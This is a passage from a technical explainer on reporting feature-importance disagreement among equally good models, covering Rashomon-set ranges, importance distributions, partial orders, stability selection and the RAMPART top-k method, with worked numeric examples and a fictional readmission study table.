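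To save training time, Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models and adding more, up to 25, only if some pairs remain unclear. They estimate that this would take about 12 models on average. Testing the same pairs repeatedly increases the risk of a false result, and they offer the scheme as a practical rule without a guarantee.

Averaging over more models from one family does not remove the differences between families. In the earlier example with the outcome $x_1x_2 + 0.4x_3$, an average of 1,000 linear models would still rank $x_3$ first, while an average of networks that had learned the product would rank it last. Averaging over 20 runs in the freight study also left clear differences between the models' top-5 lists.

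The benchmarks by Paillard and colleagues largely avoid this problem, because both forests and MLPs could learn the simulated functions almost perfectly from enough noise-free data. An analyst could average across families, but would have to decide how to weight each family, and the ensemble-size formula does not help with that choice. Caraker and colleagues also warn that averaging SHAP values from models that learned different kinds of function can add noise instead of cancelling arbitrary choices.

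## Reporting ranges, ties and selection frequencies

Averaging methods such as DASH reduce many models to one ranking, which hides how much the models disagree. The alternative is to report the disagreement.

### The lowest and highest importance among good models

Fisher and colleagues define model class reliance as the range of a feature's importance over the whole Rashomon set:

$$\Big[\min_{f\in\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} MR_j(f),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)} MR_j(f)\Big]$$

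$MR_j$ is the model reliance defined earlier, which equals 1 when shuffling the feature does no harm.

Suppose a health score is the sum of age, a clinic blood pressure reading and random noise, each with a variance of 1. The table also includes shoe size and a home blood pressure reading, which has a correlation of 0.98 with the clinic reading. Age and shoe size are unrelated to each other and to blood pressure. The model class contains all linear models without negative weights, and a model counts as good if its squared error is at most 5% above the best.

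| Feature | Reliance of the best model | Range over good models |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| Clinic reading | 3.0 | 1.0 to 3.3 |
| Shoe size | 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.0 |

The best model relies equally on age and the clinic reading, but their ranges differ. Every good model needs age. The clinic reading is replaceable, because a model that uses the home reading instead has an error of 1.04, within the limit of 1.05. No good model needs shoe size, though in a real sample chance correlations would widen its range slightly.

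As with the two height columns earlier, dropping both blood pressure readings loses the information and doubles the error from 1 to 2. The definition also works for groups of features. Shuffling both readings together gives a range of 2.5 to 3.3, the same as for age, so every good model needs at least one of the two readings.

Separate ranges do not show this trade-off. The home reading ranges from 1.0 to 3.0, so a reader who saw only the two ranges might conclude that a good model could ignore both readings. A variable importance cloud shows the trade-off because it records each good model's reliance on all the features together. Dong and Rudin plot the cloud for two features at a time. A downward slope means models that rely less on one feature rely more on the other, as with the two readings. An upward slope means one feature matters only when the other does too.

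### Finding all the good trees

Calculating these ranges requires searching through every good model, which is hard for most model classes. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, did this for small decision trees. With ten yes-or-no features and a depth of at most four, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees. Their program grows trees piece by piece and abandons a partial tree once even perfect predictions in its unfinished branches could not bring it within the tolerance. The resulting set can still be very large, and on the COMPAS data, one setting with a tolerance of 15% gave 10¹² trees.

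Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, produce the trees in order from best to worst, so the analyst can stop after any number. They used 20 bootstrap resamples of each of 29 datasets to test how many trees a stable top-5 list needs. To score a feature, they removed it and measured how much worse the best available trees became. They then compared the rankings from the best tree and the best 100 trees with the ranking from the best 10,000.

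| Agreement with the ranking from 10,000 trees | Best tree only | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 | 19 of 29 datasets | 26 of 29 |
| Kendall's tau of at least 0.7 | 5 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

Two top-5 lists that differ by one feature have a similarity of 0.67, so the 0.8 must be an average over resamples. For example, the lists could be identical in 40% of resamples and differ by one feature in the rest. On ten datasets, the single best tree did not meet even this standard. A hundred trees were usually enough for the top five, but not for the full ranking. The comparison concerns the number of trees and does not show whether the list would change with a new sample of data.

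### Combining good models across resamples

A feature's importance range can change greatly from sample to sample. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap resamples from a simulated table of 124 rows. The number of good trees per resample varied from ten to more than ten thousand. In one resample, a feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, where 0 means no importance, so some good trees did not depend on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which would suggest that every good tree depended on it.

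Their method combines the resamples:

1. Draw a bootstrap resample of the rows.
2. Find all the good models for that resample.
3. Calculate the feature's importance in each of them, and the share of models in which it is at most $k$.
4. Repeat for many resamples and average the shares.

Doing this for every value of $k$ gives a full distribution of the feature's importance. Each resample counts equally, however many good models it has.

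With $B$ resamples, the estimated share at a given $k$ lies within $t$ of its value for infinitely many resamples, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$B \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

For an error of 0.075, this gives 267 resamples at 90% confidence and 471 at 99%. The paper reports 471 for 90% confidence, which is more cautious than its own formula requires. The guarantee covers only the error from stopping at $B$ resamples, not any mismatch between the original table and the population.

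A separate theorem connects the result to the process that generated the data. It assumes that if the good models' errors closely match those of the true process, their feature importances also closely match those of the true process. Exact duplicate columns violate this assumption, because a model that uses the copy makes the same errors as the true process but relies on a different column.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four simulated processes. It separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones perfectly, but so did four simpler methods. In a harder test, they computed importance intervals from one training set and compared them with the true model's importance on 500 new datasets. The intervals contained 95% of these values, while every alternative missed nearly all the values for at least one feature. Coverage alone favours wide intervals, so the stability test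 is a useful addition. Across 50 independent datasets, the intervals had a median similarity of 0.69, compared with less than 0.55 for model class reliance and importance clouds on the processes with noise.

The two kinds of summary can support different conclusions. In data on HIV-infected cells, Donnelly and colleagues found a 78.4% probability that the gene LINC00486 had an importance above zero, the highest of 100 genes. They take this as strong evidence that good models need the gene. However, its range of importance included zero in 96.2% of resamples, so there was almost always a good tree that did not use it. Most good trees use the gene, but it is replaceable under the interpretation of ranges given above.

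### Ranking features only when all good models agree

Caraker and colleagues' theorem does not rule out a ranking with ties. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) construct such rankings for the scores of a single row. They place feature $i$ above feature $j$ only if every good model gives $i$ the larger absolute score. The result is a partial order, which leaves two features unranked relative to each other when the good models disagree on their order.

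One example uses five MLPs trained on 1,000 simulated rows. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ play identical roles in the true function, and $x_4$ plays none. All five networks predicted well, with errors between 0.47 and 0.62 for an outcome with a standard deviation of 4.91. For a row where $x_1$ and $x_2$ had the same value, four networks ranked $x_2$ higher. The fifth ranked $x_1$ higher, and it had the second-lowest error. Averaging the predictions gave SHAP values of 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$, a difference that the true function does not support. The partial order places $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$ but does not rank them against each other. It omits $x_4$ because the networks disagreed about the sign of its score.

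Every comparison in the partial order also holds in the averaged model's ranking, as long as all the averaged models belong to the good set. The method therefore removes doubtful comparisons without adding new ones.

Ranking features by majority vote can produce a cycle. Suppose three models rank three features as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A. Requiring every model to agree prevents such cycles, but it may seem too strict, since one model among 1,000 can block a statement. Laberge and colleagues argue that a disagreeing model within the tolerance is still a good model, so its existence is reason enough for doubt.

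Agreement among a few models is weaker evidence than agreement among all good models. If 10% of all good networks would rank two features in the opposite order, five networks chosen at random would still all agree with the majority 59% of the time. For linear models, kernel regression and random forests, Laberge and colleagues can search a whole set of good models instead. On census income data, they included forests with an error rate of up to 17%, about three percentage points above the best, and 54% of the possible statements about signs and order held for every forest in the set.

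### How often a feature is selected

Stability selection asks how often a feature makes the list. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, describe a procedure that works with any selection method:

1. Draw half of the rows at random, without replacement.
2. Run the selection method on them. This could be a lasso, or a network whose top five features the analyst keeps.
3. Repeat, perhaps 100 times, and record how often each feature appears.
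4. Keep the features whose frequency reaches a threshold $\pi$.

If each run selects $q$ of the $d$ features on average, the expected number of noise features that pass a threshold above one half is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{d}$$

For top-5 lists from 57 features, as in the stroke study, a 90% threshold gives an upper bound of 0.55 noise features. With 20 features the bound is 1.56, which is a weak guarantee for a list of five.

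The bound needs two assumptions. The selection method must do no worse than random guessing, and the noise features must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them would not change their selection probabilities. Correlation can easily break exchangeability, because a noise feature that is correlated with a true driver will be selected more often than other noise features.

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by bounding the number of selected features that have a low probability of selection, whether or not they are noise. Their version repeatedly splits the rows into two halves and runs the selection on each half. In their example, each run selects 50 of 1,000 features and the threshold is 60%. The procedure then keeps, on average, at most a quarter as many features of below-average selection probability as a single run on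 half the data would.

This guards against unrepeatable selections, but a noise feature that reliably resembles a driver can still pass. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) targets such features by adding random noise to the columns in each run.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the original stability selection method on 115 bacterial samples with 4,088 gene measurements, after scrambling all but six of the genes. A lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 scrambled genes. Stability selection chose four of the unscrambled genes before any scrambled one, and a version that also randomised the lasso chose all six first. The test was favourable because scrambling had removed the correlations between the six genes and the others.

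A selection-frequency threshold can miss relevant features that can replace each other. If a lasso picks the clinic blood pressure reading in half of the runs and the home reading in the other half, neither passes a 60% threshold, although every run selected blood pressure. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest also counting how often at least one member of a related group appears. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) recommends making $q$, the number of features selected in each run, large enough to include all the relevant features, and a top-5 list may be too short for that.

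### A guarantee for an ordered top-k list

Selection frequencies do not guarantee the order within a list. Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, address this with an algorithm called RAMPART:

1. Draw a "minipatch", a small random sample of both rows and features.
2. Train a model on it and rank its features with any importance score.
3. Repeat for many minipatches, and average each feature's rank over the ones that contain it.
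4. Keep the better half of the features and start again with new minipatches.
5. Stop halving when the next cut could leave fewer than $k$ features, and report the final ranking.

With 64 features and $k = 5$, the algorithm ranks 64, 32, 16 and then 8 features, so it uses more of its computation to separate the features near the top that have similar scores.

Their theorem makes four assumptions:

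- No feature in the true top $k$ ties with another feature.
- When two features share a minipatch, the more important one ranks higher more than half the time.
- When only one of them is present, the more important one still gets the better average rank.
- Correct orderings have a larger average margin than incorrect ones.

Without the halving, a number of minipatches of order

$$\frac{d^3}{m}\ln\!\left(\frac{kd}{\delta}\right)$$

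is enough to rank the top $k$ correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $m$ is the number of features per minipatch. With halving over $T \ge 3$ rounds, the same order of effort gives at least $1-\delta/2-\delta/T$. For $\delta$ = 5% and four rounds, the guarantee rises from 95% to 96.25%. The formula leaves out a constant, so it does not tell an analyst how many minipatches to run. It does show that doubling the number of features multiplies the requirement by about eight.

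In simulations with 500 features, ten of them relevant, RAMPART ranked features more accurately than sorting by SHAP or permutation scores did. The tests included small neural networks. RAMPART's advantage was clearest when the relevant features differed widely in importance. Rankings are also least likely to flip in that case.

The assumption of no ties excludes the hardest case, two equally important features. Minipatches also change what the ranking measures. Each first-round minipatch contains ten of the 64 features, so only 14% of those with the clinic reading also include the home reading. In the rest, the clinic reading is assigned all of blood pressure's importance. Both readings can therefore rank near the top, even though a full model needs only one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that high correlation remains a challenge.

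### Which changes each method covers

The set of all good models in a class includes any model from that class that a new seed could produce, as long as its error is low enough. Methods that retrain one procedure capture variation due to the seed only if the seed changes between runs.

| Method | New training rows | New seed | Other architectures or families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model class reliance and importance clouds | No | Yes | If the class includes them |
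| Rashomon Importance Distribution | Yes | Yes | If the class includes them |
| Partial orders | No | Yes | If the class includes them |
| Stability selection | Yes | If the seed changes | Only with a mix of models |
| RAMPART | Yes | If the seed changes | Only with a mix of models |

The last column is mostly theoretical. Donnelly and colleagues could find all the good models only for sparse trees, linear models and generalised linear models. A range for small trees does not cover an MLP. CASHomon sets span several model families but omit some good models within each.

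The range is even harder to compute for neural networks. Fisher and colleagues point out that computing it is an open problem for model classes where finding the lowest error is also an open problem. Laberge and colleagues suggest training a few networks to be as different as possible. In practice, most analysts will have an ordinary sample of trained networks, whose range can only be narrower than the full one. If a feature ranks unusually low in 5% of networks, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them. Such a sample is still useful for predicting what the next training run will probably produce, but it is weaker evidence that every good network needs a given feature.

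The choice of tolerance can change the conclusion. In the blood pressure example, lowering it from 5% to 1% changes the range for the clinic reading from 1.0–3.3 to 1.5–3.2, so a replaceable feature becomes one that every good model relies on. Arslan and colleagues avoid choosing a tolerance by fixing the number of trees, but that number is just as arbitrary. Laberge and colleagues look for a value at which a small increase would not overturn many statements, and admit that no clear rule exists. Choosing the tolerance before seeing the rankings, and also reporting results for a stricter and a looser one, at least shows readers how much the results depend on it.

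### A worked reporting table

A fictional study predicts hospital readmission from 12 features. The analyst makes 50 training splits and trains a logistic regression, a boosted-tree model and an MLP on each, using a new seed for every model. All 150 models meet a tolerance set in advance. The analyst ranks each model's features with the same SHAP method, background rows and scoring rows, after checking that rescoring a fixed model barely changes its ranking.

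Each cell shows a feature's median rank, its lowest and highest ranks in brackets, and the share of models that rank it in their top five.

| Feature | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous admissions | 1 (1–2), 100% | 1 (1–3), 100% | 1 (1–4), 100% |
| Age | 3 (2–5), 100% | 2 (1–4), 100% | 3 (1–7), 92% |
| Creatinine | 4 (2–9), 70% | 5 (2–10), 56% | 5 (2–11), 54% |
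| Kidney filtration rate | 6 (2–10), 42% | 5 (2–9), 58% | 6 (2–12), 48% |
| Blood glucose | 10 (7–12), 0% | 3 (2–6), 94% | 4 (1–8), 86% |
| Day of admission | 11 (8–12), 0% | 11 (7–12), 0% | 10 (6–12), 0% |

The analyst can report that previous admissions ranked in the top five in every model. Creatinine and the filtration rate both measure kidney function, so the analyst also counts how often at least one of them ranks in the top five. The frequencies are 100%, 98% and 96%, so kidney function is a much more stable finding than either measurement alone.

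The families need separate columns because pooling can hide differences between them. Blood glucose is in the top five in 60% of all 150 models, but that rate doesn't describe any of the families. The families probably differ because glucose has a curved effect, which the analyst could test by adding a curved glucose term to the logistic regression.

Day of admission never reached the top five. If the 50 models in a family were independent, zero appearances would be compatible with a true frequency of up to 6%, but their splits overlap, so the evidence is weaker than that. Claiming that the hospital can stop collecting this feature would still require the retraining test described earlier.
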